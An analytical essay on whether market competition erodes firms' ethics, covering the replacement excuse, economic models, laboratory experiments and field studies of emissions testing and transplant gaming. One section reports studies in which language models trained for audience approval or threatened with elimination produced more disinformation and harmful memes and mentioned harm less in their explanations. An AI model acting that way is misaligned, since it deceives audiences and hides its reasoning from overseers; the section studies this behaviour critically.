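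MacAskill accepts that people in such jobs may burn out or adopt their colleagues' values. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, later retreated from its own use of the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that anyone who uses replaceability to show that a job has little impact needs a much more detailed analysis. It suggested, among other things, asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the applicant. A company could ask its customer the same question, although a customer who wants the goods has an incentive to exaggerate how easily it could get them elsewhere.

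### Whether a company has integrity to protect

Williams's argument depends on George having built part of his life around a conviction. A company has no life of that kind. Its staff and owners change, and its board can rewrite its mission statement. But the people inside it do have convictions, and a chemist at an arms company can have George's reasons for refusing to make nerve gas.

It is less clear that a director may refuse on the company's behalf, since the shareholders bear most of the cost. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He objects that people who follow this principle may keep their hands clean at someone else's expense. This is a serious objection to directors turning down a profitable sale to satisfy their own consciences.

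The objection that directors who choose restraint are spending shareholders' money has less force if the shareholders agree with them. In Hart and Zingales's example, shareholders vote for the clean option only because it prevents damage. But some people also mind profiting from damage they cannot prevent, so they have a reason to vote for restraint even when replacement is certain (R = 1). If most shareholders feel that way, the directors are spending the money as its owners wish.

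It also matters what the company has committed to. MacAskill argues that integrity gives no reason to refuse when the refusal rests on a mistake. An environmentalist whose real aim is lower emissions has no reason to refuse an oil job in which she would lower them. By the same reasoning, a company committed to reducing global emissions does not betray that aim by selling oil that others would certainly have supplied. But a company committed to making no weapons breaks that commitment when it fills its first order, even if a rival would have filled it instead.

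### When every rival has the same excuse

If company A may sell a harmful product because company B otherwise would, then B may sell it for the same reason. Both can be right about what the other would do. Together they cause a harm that they could have prevented by both refusing, and neither accepts responsibility for it.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the objection "what if everyone did that?" A's act can fairly be described as "selling when someone else would otherwise sell", and if everyone did that, the outcome would be the same as now. A version of the test that ignores how others will behave can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms and its enemies do not.

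Still, the excuse depends on what the others are doing. While B is ready to sell, A's refusal prevents nothing. If every other supplier has refused and will keep refusing, a company that sells causes the whole harm and has no excuse. It also takes business that the others gave up, which looks unfair. Glover accepts complaints of unfairness only when one person's shirking makes things harder for the rest, as when someone stops helping to push a car. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody.

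If a company sells a harmful product only because its rivals would sell it anyway, that gives it no reason to oppose a law that stops all of them from selling it. If it lobbies against such a law, it helps keep replacement certain (R = 1) and can no longer treat its rivals' readiness to sell as beyond its control.

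## When competition penalises a careful firm and when it does not

A company that rejects the replacement excuse still has to bear the cost of its restraint. Economists disagree about whether a firm facing strong competition can afford that cost.

### The pessimistic theory

*Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (Baumol and Batey Blackman, 1992) argues that perfect competition drives out generous firms along with inefficient ones. Ponthière and Stevens (2024) summarise the argument in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*. Competition pushes the price down to an efficient producer's cost, so a firm that spends money on something its customers don't pay for, such as investment in a poor neighbourhood, has higher costs than its rivals. If it raises its price, they take its customers, and if it doesn't, it loses money on every sale. The exceptions are good deeds that pay for themselves, for instance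 as advertising, and firms with some market power. CVS may have had such power, as it was one of three big pharmacy chains when it stopped selling cigarettes.

Baumol did not much regret this. He called the idea of firms pursuing society's objectives by themselves "a rather frightening proposition", because it would let managers decide what everyone else should value. He wanted voters to set the rules and thought a responsible firm was one that did not lobby to undermine them.

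*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) describes a more gradual process. It assumes that a business owner values ethical conduct but spends less on it when she is poorer, as she would on holidays. If a rival cuts costs by hiring children, the market price falls and so does her income, which makes her less willing to pay for an adult workforce. This can happen well before her business is at risk, though in the extreme case she must hire children or close.

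Shleifer's other examples are corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. A bribe that gets an importer out of paying a tariff lowers his costs, so honest importers lose business to him, and neither he nor the official has a reason to report it. A bribe for a permit that a firm was already entitled to raises its costs, which gives it a reason to complain. Competition between firms spreads only the first kind of bribe. Firms that manipulate earnings are competing for investors' money. A young technology company that pays its bills by issuing shares may not survive if it reports honest figures while its rivals inflate theirs.

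Shleifer gives these as examples and does not measure whether the practices are more common where competition is stronger. He concludes that protest can influence Nike, because its brand earns it profits above the competitive level, but not a subcontractor that barely covers its costs.

He also doubts that customers and investors will eventually punish bad conduct, since the honest firms may be gone by then. He is optimistic about the long run because he thinks competition makes countries richer, and that richer people pay more for ethical behaviour, enforce their laws better and tend to adopt less tribal moral views. Even if this is true of whole societies over decades, it does not help a subcontractor stay in business this year.

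### Why the strength of competition may not matter

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a very different conclusion. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of care that buyers can see. Buyers weigh the price against what the care is worth to them. Each firm's owner wants profit but also places some value on the good that the care does for each unit sold.

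In a simplified case, a safer design adds 5 to the cost of each unit, and customers and the owner each value it at 3 per unit. The firm makes the ordinary version for 90 and sells it for 100, a margin of 10. If it switches to the safer design, it can charge 103 without losing customers, because the price increase equals what the change is worth to them. Its unit cost rises to 95, so its margin falls to 8. The owner gives up 2 of profit per unit for something she values at 3.

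New rivals now force the price of the ordinary version down to 94. The owner's margin is 4 with the ordinary design and 2 with the safer one, so she still gives up 2 for a safer design that is worth 3 to her. Competition has reduced her income without changing which design she prefers.

The general condition is

αW′(a) − φ′(a) = c′(a)

Here a is the level of care, W(a) the social benefit per unit, α the weight the owner gives that benefit, and c(a) the unit cost. The term φ(a) is the burden that care places on customers, which is negative when they like it. Primes mark the effect of a little more care. The owner adds care until the value of a little more to her and her customers combined equals its cost. The condition does not depend on how many rivals she has or how readily customers switch.

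The same holds when customers prefer a careless supplier, as with officials who want bribes, patients who want opioids they don't need, or buyers misled by advertising. A careful firm then has to charge less to keep its customers. When competition is fiercer, more of them would leave if it didn't, which is the effect critics of markets emphasise. But fiercer competition also shrinks the profit on each customer, so the owner gives up less when she puts her scruples first, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly.

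The replacement rate does not affect this decision because the firm adjusts its price to keep its customers. The result therefore applies to a firm that makes its product safer and keeps selling it, but not to a firm that withdraws the product, which has no price to adjust.

Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the safer design is worth 3 to the owner however poor she becomes, whereas Shleifer's owner values it less as her profits fall. If falling profits cut that value to 1.5, she and her customers would together value the design at only 4.5, less than its cost of 5, and she would drop it even with a margin of 4. Such a fall seems plausible for someone who lives off a single shop, but less so for a shareholder who has a small part of her savings in the company.

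### Where the margin runs out

The safer design reduces the margin by 2, so the firm breaks even on it only if the ordinary version has a margin of at least 2. If the ordinary version costs 90 and sells for 91, the safer one costs 95 and sells for 94. The owner would still like to make it, but the firm loses 1 on every sale and can continue only if somebody covers the loss. Baumol's argument is about this situation, in which the firm can't afford the care its owner is willing to pay for.

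When competition penalises a careful firm, the usual cause is careless rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if all firms are alike and customers have to buy from one of them, prices stay above costs even when competition is strong. Every firm pays for the safer design, and the price rises to cover it. But a rival whose owner cares less can undercut the others. When competition for customers who prefer carelessness becomes intense, every firm ends up close to the standard of the least scrupulous profit-making one, so the most ethical firms lower their standards the most.

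Non-profits are exposed for the same reason. They already charge no more than their costs, so they have no margin to give up. In the model, one profit-making competitor can lower care across a whole market of non-profits from the best level to its own. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shield non-profits from such rivals than weaken competition in general.

Even then, a firm can keep up the care that other people pay for. If engineers accept lower wages to work for a careful firm, or investors accept lower returns, its costs fall and it can match a careless rival's price, whereas the owner's conscience does not lower its costs.

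Ponthière and Stevens think this exception matters more in practice than the main result. They give an example with one virtuous firm, one indifferent firm and customers who value care. Customers' wishes alone would lead either firm to choose a care level of 1, and the virtuous owner's values raise her firm's level to 1.75. The strength of competition depends on a number equal to the margin two identical firms would earn, and a lower number means stronger competition. The virtuous firm stays at 1.75 as long as this number is at least 5.28. Its care falls to 1.57 when the number is 3, to 1.34 when it is 1, and to 1.11 when it is 0.1, by which point little remains of the increase due to the owner's values.

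The erosion starts early partly because the virtuous owner cuts her price to win customers away from the careless firm, and the cut uses up margin that could have paid for care. If she priced for profit alone, her firm could afford the full 1.75 until the number fell to just under 1, though by then it would have almost no customers.

### When the firm cannot change its price

The cancelling effects also depend on flexible prices. If a regulator fixes doctors' fees, a doctor who refuses to prescribe unnecessary opioids can't make up for it by charging less. Patients who want the pills go elsewhere, and more of them leave when there are more doctors nearby. Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition reduces care in this case. A higher fixed fee strengthens the effect, because the doctor loses more income with each patient who leaves. A generous margin can therefore discourage care, even though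 it pays for care in Baumol's theory.

When prices are fixed and customers value care, more competition makes firms more careful, because they can attract customers only through better conduct.

### What buyers can see and what they will pay

When buyers can't see the care or don't value it, they pay nothing extra for it. The irrelevance result still holds, but the owner bears the whole cost. An owner who values the safer design at 3 will not spend 5 on it, whether she is a monopolist or has fifty rivals. An owner who values it at 6 would, but she needs a margin of 5, where 2 was enough before.

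The result changes if buyers know how an industry behaves on average but can't tell its firms apart. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, point to scandals such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which damaged the reputation of other carmakers. In their model, each of n firms pays the full cost of its own care, but that care raises the industry average, and so what customers will pay, by only 1/n as much as a monopolist's would. A monopolist in the earlier example would adopt the safer design, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. With two firms, neither would adopt it, because each could charge only 1.5 more, and 3 + 1.5 is less than 5.

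The fraction may be even smaller where firms compete on price. A better industry average makes the rivals' products more attractive too, so a careful firm that raises its price may lose customers to them. A credible label, such as a fair-trade mark, helps because it lets buyers reward the firm that earned it.

By the same reasoning, competition can make a firm more careful when buyers dislike care. Suppose care costs nothing to provide, but customers would pay 4 less for the product. An owner who values care at 3 won't provide it as a monopolist. With one rival, her care lowers what customers will pay by only 2, so she provides it.

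Customers may also care more than their purchases suggest. Ponthière and Stevens cite a 2018 German study by Ulrich Frey and Frauke Pirscher, in which a fair number of people expressed moral concern for farm animals but would not pay more for their welfare. If customers who value the safer design at 3 will pay only 1 for it, the owner has to give up 4 for something worth 3 to her, so she keeps the ordinary version. Competition doesn't cause this, but the irrelevance result still doesn't show that markets in general produce enough care, since the level of care can be too low at every level of competition.

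### Care that does not scale with sales

Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the owner's concern grows with the number of units she sells. Some people follow rules instead, and want to run a clean business whatever its size. If that is worth 300 to an owner and the safer design costs her 2 per unit after the higher price, she adopts it when she sells 100 units and drops it when she sells 200. Competition that expands each firm's sales then erodes care, while competition that divides the same customers among more firms strengthens it. (An owner who would never break the rule at any price is unaffected, as long as she stays in business.)

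Fixed costs have the opposite effect. A testing programme may cost 1,000 a year however many units the firm sells. If customers and the owner together value the testing at 6 per unit, it is worth 1,800 a year to a firm selling 300 units. If new entrants halve the firm's sales, the testing is worth only 900 and the firm stops doing it, even though its margin on each unit could still be healthy.

### Competition that rewards care, and competition that exploits mistakes

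When customers will pay more for care than it costs, a firm can be careful without a scrupulous owner or a profit margin to draw on. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou, Ralf Martin and Alexandra Roulet, studies this case. According to Dewatripont and Tirole, it finds in both theory and data that competition pushes profit-maximising firms towards greener innovation. Firms with near-identical products compete away each other's profits, so they have a strong incentive to develop something customers like better. Only the customers care about the environment in the model, so it does not test whether an owner's scruples survive competition.

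Customers who misjudge a product are a harder case. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, consider a borrower who chooses a flexible loan because she expects to repay it early, then makes only the minimum payments and owes far more interest than she expected. Borrowers can avoid this by making the effort to think the contract through, and more of them do so when the mistake would cost them more. Harsher terms therefore leave a monopolist with fewer borrowers to exploit, which gives it a selfish reason to hold back.

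Competing firms lose that reason. Each has to offer the contract that looks best to a borrower who expects to repay early, and a gentler contract that still broke even would look worse to her. Competition passes some of the lenders' profit to borrowers, but it can also make the terms harsher, and borrowers can end up worse off overall because of the effort they spend guarding against those terms. A regulator who saw more borrowers avoiding the mistake might wrongly conclude that the market was fixing the problem. Balzer and Young show only that this can happen. If the number of people who make the mistake were fixed, competition would help them.

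### Which theory applies

These features of a market help to show whether competition will penalise a careful firm:

- The firm's margin, compared with the cost of care minus what customers will pay for it. If the margin is smaller, Baumol is right about this firm, whatever its owner wants.
- Whether careless rivals sell to the same customers. If every firm bears the cost, because of a law or shared values, the price can rise to cover it.
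- Whether the firm can change its price. Where fees are fixed and customers prefer a careless supplier, expect more competition to mean less care.
- What buyers know. They may be able to judge this firm, only its industry, or neither. More rivals weaken the reward for care in the second case.
- Whether the cost of care rises with sales. If it is a lump sum, sales per firm matter as well as margins.
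- Whose income falls when profits do. Shleifer's argument is strongest for owners who depend on one business.
- Whether buyers understand what they are agreeing to. If they don't, a low advertised price may be a sign of harsher terms.

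## Reading the laboratory experiments on markets and morals

Whether competition makes sellers less scrupulous depends partly on how people behave in markets. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that an owner's values stay the same no matter how many rivals she has. Experimenters can test assumptions like this by offering volunteers money to cause a small but real harm and varying whether they decide alone or in a market.

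### Money or a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave volunteers in Bonn a choice between money and a mouse's life. The instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), described a healthy young mouse with a life expectancy of about two years. The volunteers also watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. The choice was real, because the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones the volunteers saved.

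Some volunteers decided alone, once, whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, and if the seller and buyer agreed, they kept the money and the mouse died. The rest traded in a market of seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Of those deciding alone, 45.9% took the €10. About 72% of sellers in the two-person market and 75.9% in the many-person market accepted €10 or less. The setting made little difference to choices about morally neutral goods.

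In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that traders in large markets excuse themselves by thinking that someone else would buy or sell if they didn't. That excuse cannot explain the two-person result, because either trader could save the mouse by refusing, which made the replacement rate R zero. Yet most of the increase in the share willing to let the mouse die had already occurred with two traders. Adding fourteen more raised the share by only about 4 points.

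Falk and Szech also found that the price of a mouse's life fell steeply in the larger market, and took this as a further sign of moral decline. The fall is weak evidence of that because the market had nine sellers and only seven buyers. Sellers had to undercut one another, so the price could fall even if nobody's scruples changed. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, cite later experiments by Matthias Sutter and others in support of this objection.

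### Repetition or the market

The volunteers who decided alone chose once, but the traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used each trader's lowest price from any round. Each trader therefore had ten chances to give in. A trader with an independent 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds (1 − 0.9^10).

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed this and several smaller differences. For example, each pair of traders had €20 at stake and each trader had a partner who also gained, while the volunteers deciding alone had €10 and no partner. They ran a new experiment with 666 participants in Zurich, in which taking money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough for a leprosy patient's operation in India. In the market version, two people bargained over how to split 20 francs. In the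 other version, one person decided which splits to accept and a passive partner received the rest. Some groups did this once and others ten times.

Bartling and colleagues found the same kind of gap as Falk and Szech when they compared a single individual decision with ten rounds of trading. The gap disappeared when they compared individuals and traders who had made the same number of decisions. They concluded that repetition, rather than the market, had caused the erosion.

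Companies also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, which may well weaken their managers' scruples. But if repetition is the cause, it would affect a monopolist's managers just as much, and weaker competition would not help.

The question is still open because researchers disagree about which non-market choice to compare markets with. In the Zurich experiment, a decision-maker who took the money also gave some to a partner, which made taking it look a little kinder. Ziegler and colleagues prefer a plain choice between one's own gain and someone else's loss. They had people make that choice as many times as others traded, and still found some moral erosion in a market where each person could trade one unit.

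### When someone else really would do it

A limit of one trade per person makes it hard for others to replace someone who refuses. Suppose five sellers can each earn 50 cents per harmful unit sold, there are buyers for five units, and only two of the sellers are willing to sell. If each seller may sell only one unit, two units are sold. Without the limit, the two willing sellers can supply all five. The amount of harm then depends on the least scrupulous sellers, even though nobody's morals have changed. Ziegler and colleagues call this *market selection*.

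The three reluctant sellers may then decide that refusing achieves nothing (the replacement excuse) and start selling as well. Because the market sells five units with or without them, researchers need to see who is trying to sell, not just the total, to tell whether the three have given up their scruples.

Ziegler and colleagues set up markets of five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade a single unit. In another, each could trade three, but the market was proportionally larger, so one person's refusal still made a difference. In a third, unrestricted version, any trader could serve the entire market alone.

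Morals eroded only partly in the three-unit market, about as much as in the single-unit one. In the unrestricted market, people traded as much as they would have if nobody had cared about the vaccines. The extra trade there came from many participants, not just a few unscrupulous ones. 83% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cancelled a donation, compared with 32% in the three-unit market and 16% in the single-unit one.

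The researchers then filled an unrestricted market with people whose earlier private choices had all been near the middle of the range, and told them so. Market selection could have little effect among such similar people, but morals eroded just as much. In other sessions, people traded more if they thought others would replace them, or if the researchers had led them to expect more activity from the other traders.

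That last result is the most useful for judging companies because it shows that belief in replacement can change behaviour. If an executive tells the sales team that a rival will take the order, the team may be more willing to accept it, whether or not the rival exists. The unrestricted market is also an extreme case, with R at or near 1. Rivals replace a little over half of what a small oil producer withholds, so the excuse is less true in that case and may be less persuasive.

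The 2022 revision of *Morals in multi-unit markets* also reports that people who had traded in the multi-unit markets underestimated how much the others had cared about the donations when deciding alone. A company that sees its rivals selling a harmful product may similarly conclude that they don't care about the harm, when they are selling partly because they believe others would make the sales anyway.

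### Whether a clear norm blocks the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use the replacement excuse even when others would plainly condemn the act. They describe their data as consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits use of the excuse. The 2017 version made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse at all where a norm condemned the selfish act, and used it more readily where no norm existed.

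The vaccine markets are a problem for the bolder version. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated taking €1 for oneself over a €1.50 donation as socially inappropriate. Participants in all three markets judged trading about equally inappropriate, yet those in the unrestricted market traded as if the norm did not exist. Perhaps people follow a norm more readily when making a single decision than in a busy market where they can watch others break it, but neither experiment tests that explanation. A company's code of conduct may therefore be weak protection if its staff can see competitors taking the business.

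Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested whether merely stating an excuse is enough. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a cheaper product with high emissions and a more expensive one with low emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train. The researchers carried out one of the choices for a random fifth of participants. They paid the price difference to those who had chosen the cheaper option and funded an equivalent cut in emissions for the rest.

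Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. This raised the share who chose to fly by 5.5 percentage points compared with a group that read nothing. An equivalent sentence raised the share who chose an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though with weaker statistical support. It had no clear effect on the choice between apples from New Zealand and Germany. Excuses about waste, such as that the seat would otherwise stay empty, raised the shares more, by 8 to 12 points.

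These results are preliminary. Nobody could replace a participant who gave up the money, because the emissions cut went ahead only if that participant chose it. The replacement excuse was therefore irrelevant to the real stakes, but it still swayed about one person in twenty. The waste excuse had a stronger effect, which may matter to a company that has already built a plant or filled a warehouse.

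### Markets in which many people hold back

In experimental markets run by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015), consumers chose between products that harmed a third party and fairer ones that did not. Both kinds survived, and a substantial share of buyers paid extra for the fair product. In Switzerland, consumers chose the fair product about 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than in the market, but the difference was statistically significant in only some analyses. The gap was slightly larger in China, where the researchers thought norms of responsible market behaviour were weaker.

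Most of these studies used students, but Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, recruited 2,576 people from a broad sample of the German population. Each seller had a coupon. If it went unsold, the researchers donated €18 to UNICEF, enough for 50 doses of measles vaccine. If it sold, the buyer received the €18 and paid the seller the market price. Across all versions of the experiment, only 33% of traders entered the market, and the rest gave up any chance of profit.

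In one version, traders could make their decision depend on what the others did. About 24% entered and 52% refused whatever the others did, while 23% said they would stay out if enough others did. Enough others stayed out for most of this last group to do the same, so only about 25% of traders entered the market, compared with 39% in the basic version. If the whole group had entered, the figure would have been about 47%. Participation can therefore depend heavily on what a minority of traders expects the majority to do.

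Another version gave each trader an observer, who could pay €1 to take €3 from anyone who traded. Most observers were willing to pay, and entry fell to 33%. Traders in all these versions decided only once and could trade only one coupon, so the study does not show how long their restraint would last, or whether it would hold if rivals could take over the whole market.

### Forty-five tests of one question

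Each of these teams chose one harm, one kind of market and one measure of morality. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how much such choices matter by inviting research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and 45 were ready in time. They randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to these designs, about 400 to each, half with competition and half without.

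The designs varied widely. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than someone else, which rewarded lying. In another, they competed for a £10 prize at a dull computer task and afterwards decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

In the pooled results, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If one person were picked at random from the competitive groups and one from the others, the second would behave more morally about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

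The true effect also varied from design to design, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, even with unlimited participants. In the data, seven designs showed a harmful effect at the usual 5% level, two showed a beneficial one, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that the result of one randomly chosen design could fall anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could honestly have reported that competition worsens behaviour, improves it or has no clear effect.

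The mouse experiment's rise from 46% to 76% converts to roughly 0.6 or 0.7 on the same scale, beyond the harmful end of that range. Laboratory settings may produce bigger effects, as Huber and colleagues acknowledge, or the ten rounds may have inflated this one. Either way, the result is a poor guide to the typical effect of competition. Even the small pooled effect is slightly uncertain, because the half of the designs that other teams had rated higher showed no clear effect when analyzed separately.

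But many of the designs behind the average involved a contest with no harmful product for anyone else to supply, and Huber and colleagues did not group the designs by whether someone else would do the harm if a participant refused. The average effect of competition could therefore be small even if the replacement excuse has a large effect where it applies. However, the evidence for that large effect comes mainly from one family of vaccine markets and warrants the same caution as evidence from any other single design.

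### AI agents in competition

Researchers have started to run similar experiments on AI agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 characters and chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained the two models on the winning messages, then checked whether the trained versions made more false or harmful statements.

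Misconduct increased in most cases. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained version had a 57.5% win rate against the untrained one. But many of the rates were low. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, which El and Zou report as a 14% increase. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though those posts also became more popular.

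The results do not always fit the bargain the title suggests, in which a model wins by misbehaving. One training method raised misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.9% to 1.4% but left its win rate at almost exactly 50%, so the extra misrepresentation did not help it win. El and Zou also did not train a model to please an audience without a rival. Their experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less honest, which could also happen to a monopolist's chatbot.

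In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post, with upvotes as the reward. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or invented claims about public figures. All ten models picked harmful memes more often when told they had to reach a target or face elimination, and the average rate rose from 43% to 58%. Under this pressure, several models also mentioned the harm less often when explaining their choices.

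In a tournament between the ten models, however, the less harmful ones did better. The top three picked harmful memes in 22% to 23% of rounds, and the bottom two in about 90%. This result owes a lot to the rules, because Sakib and colleagues set the rewards and the risk of removal so that a harmful meme was always the worse choice on average. The bottom two were also fairly small models, which may have played badly. El and Zou's simulation had no penalty for false claims, so misconduct could be an advantage. This difference in penalties is the main reason the two studies disagree about whether harm wins.

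The MemeEconomy figures also allow a rough comparison between the effects of competition and the threat of elimination. Averaged across the ten models, harmful memes made up 46% of choices in the tournament, close to the 43% for models playing alone without pressure and well below the 58% for those threatened with elimination. The comparison is only suggestive because the tournament differed in other ways, but Sakib and colleagues also identify the elimination rule as the main cause of the increase, based on their own tests. Punishment seemed to do little to deter harmful choices. Models picked a harmful meme 63% of the time after moderators had removed their previous post and 35% of the time otherwise, though part of that gap must arise because the models that posted the most harmful memes also had the most posts removed.

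### What the experiments leave out about firms

A volunteer who refused to trade lost at most €20, and no human participant could go bankrupt. These experiments therefore do not test Baumol's argument that competition drives careful firms out of the market, or Shleifer's argument that falling income makes owners less scrupulous. In most of the experiments, participants also had to either cause the harm or give up the money. A real firm can often make its product safer and charge more for it, which is the case Dewatripont and Tirole analyse.

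Companies also divide their decisions. A salesperson finds the customer, a lawyer checks the contract and a board approves the budget, so each can regard the harm as someone else's responsibility. But each can also raise objections with colleagues, whom two strangers bargaining for three minutes don't have. Managers spend shareholders' money, whereas the volunteers spent their own. When Sakib and colleagues had three of their models advise a client instead of playing for themselves, harmful choices rose by 9 points on average, but managers may not respond as those models did.

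The experimenters told participants exactly what harm they would cause and made sure it happened. A company selling a new chemical may have only disputed evidence of harm, which gives its managers more room to believe what suits them. But the company also has customers who remember and regulators who can fine it. The nearest equivalent in these studies is the German observers, whose power to punish reduced trading only modestly.

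Finally, the researchers assigned people to roles at random for an hour or two, whereas companies choose their staff and promote some of them over many years. A manager who keeps turning down profitable orders may lose the job to someone who accepts them, which would change the firm's conduct without changing anyone's values.

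## Checking field evidence that competition increases misconduct

Field studies examine real firms that could lose customers and licences, but researchers can't randomly assign competitors to them. Garages, for example, cluster in cities, where cars and drivers differ from those in the countryside. New firms also choose which markets to enter, and whatever attracts them may also affect how firms there behave. A difference in conduct between markets with many firms and markets with few may therefore have nothing to do with competition.

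Misconduct is also hard to count. In 2010, New York State carried out nearly 7,000 audits of the garages that test vehicle emissions, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but those penalties cover only the garages it caught. If inspectors watched areas with many garages more closely, they would record more offences there even if garages behaved the same everywhere. Complaints are no better a guide, because drivers whose polluting cars pass the test have little reason to complain.

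Researchers look for traces of cheating in ordinary records. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sharp break in the distribution of car emissions test results at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, over half the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Engines don't become cleaner when the limit changes, so this is good evidence of manipulation. To show that competition causes the manipulation, researchers also need to compare firms or customers that competition should affect with others that it shouldn't.

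### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't attract drivers with a lower price, but it can pass cars that should fail and hope the owners come back for repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for postal area and each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that turned about one in 80 failures into passes.

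They then looked at how garages might be cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators that become ready again only after some driving. New York allows two unready indicators on cars built in 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. This fits the cheating explanation well, but the comparison covers all older and newer cars, not just those built around the cut-off. Older cars fail more often, so anything that raised pass rates in areas with many garages would probably have affected them more.

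Another check used 442 centres that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that these fleet centres did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, which is what one would expect if competition caused the leniency at ordinary garages. But their estimates imply that the fleet centres' pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each extra neighbour, roughly nine times the effect on ordinary garages and in the opposite direction. Evidently, crowded and quiet areas differ in something besides competition. If that difference also lowers pass rates at ordinary garages, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate, but if it affects only fleet centres, they are a poor comparison group.

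Extra rivals brought no clear benefit to owners of luxury cars, who are less likely to switch garages when there are others nearby. Garages in their first year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones, though they were slightly stricter than average where they had no rivals nearby. The state fixes the fee, so new garages can't attract customers with a low introductory price.

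The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a garage loses by honestly failing a car. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Bennett and colleagues cite repair and service costs of about $2,200 a year for one common model, of which a garage keeps around half as gross profit. If failing 100 such cars lost a garage 11 customers, it would give up about $120 of gross profit a year for each failed car, several times the test fee.

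Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of all recorded failures. Earlier studies, mostly of an older test that was easier to cheat, estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Most cheating therefore probably doesn't depend on having a rival that close, although drivers will travel further than 0.2 miles for a lenient test. Bennett and colleagues also estimate that the extra pollution is equivalent to adding a million cars. They assume that each wrongly passed car pollutes as much as 20 average ones, but that would make 39,000 cars equivalent to only 780,000.

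They caution that their results do not prove causation, since garages choose where to open. Still, the differences between older and newer cars, and between luxury cars and others, would be hard to explain without competition.

### Healthy patients in intensive care

Until March 2002, American liver patients in intensive care had priority over patients on the local waiting list who were not in intensive care. Hospitals decided whom to admit to intensive care, so they could use admission to get livers for their own patients. Newspapers reported that one Chicago patient who was supposedly in intensive care was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The hospital paid a $2 million fine. From March 2002, priority depended on blood tests instead of whether a patient was in intensive care.

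Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* compared the year before the change with the year after in 50 areas, 23 of which had a single transplant centre. The share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 13.8% to 10.4% in those 23 areas, and from 26.8% to 14.1% in areas with several centres. Transplant patients were slightly sicker on average after the change, so better health can't explain the drop.

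Fixed differences between cities can't explain it either, because Snyder compared each area with itself. He also found that in areas with several centres, the intensive-care patients who received livers scored 26.0 on the blood-test scale before the change and 31.3 after it, with higher scores meaning sicker patients. The score barely moved in areas with one centre, so competing centres had apparently been admitting healthier people to intensive care before the change.

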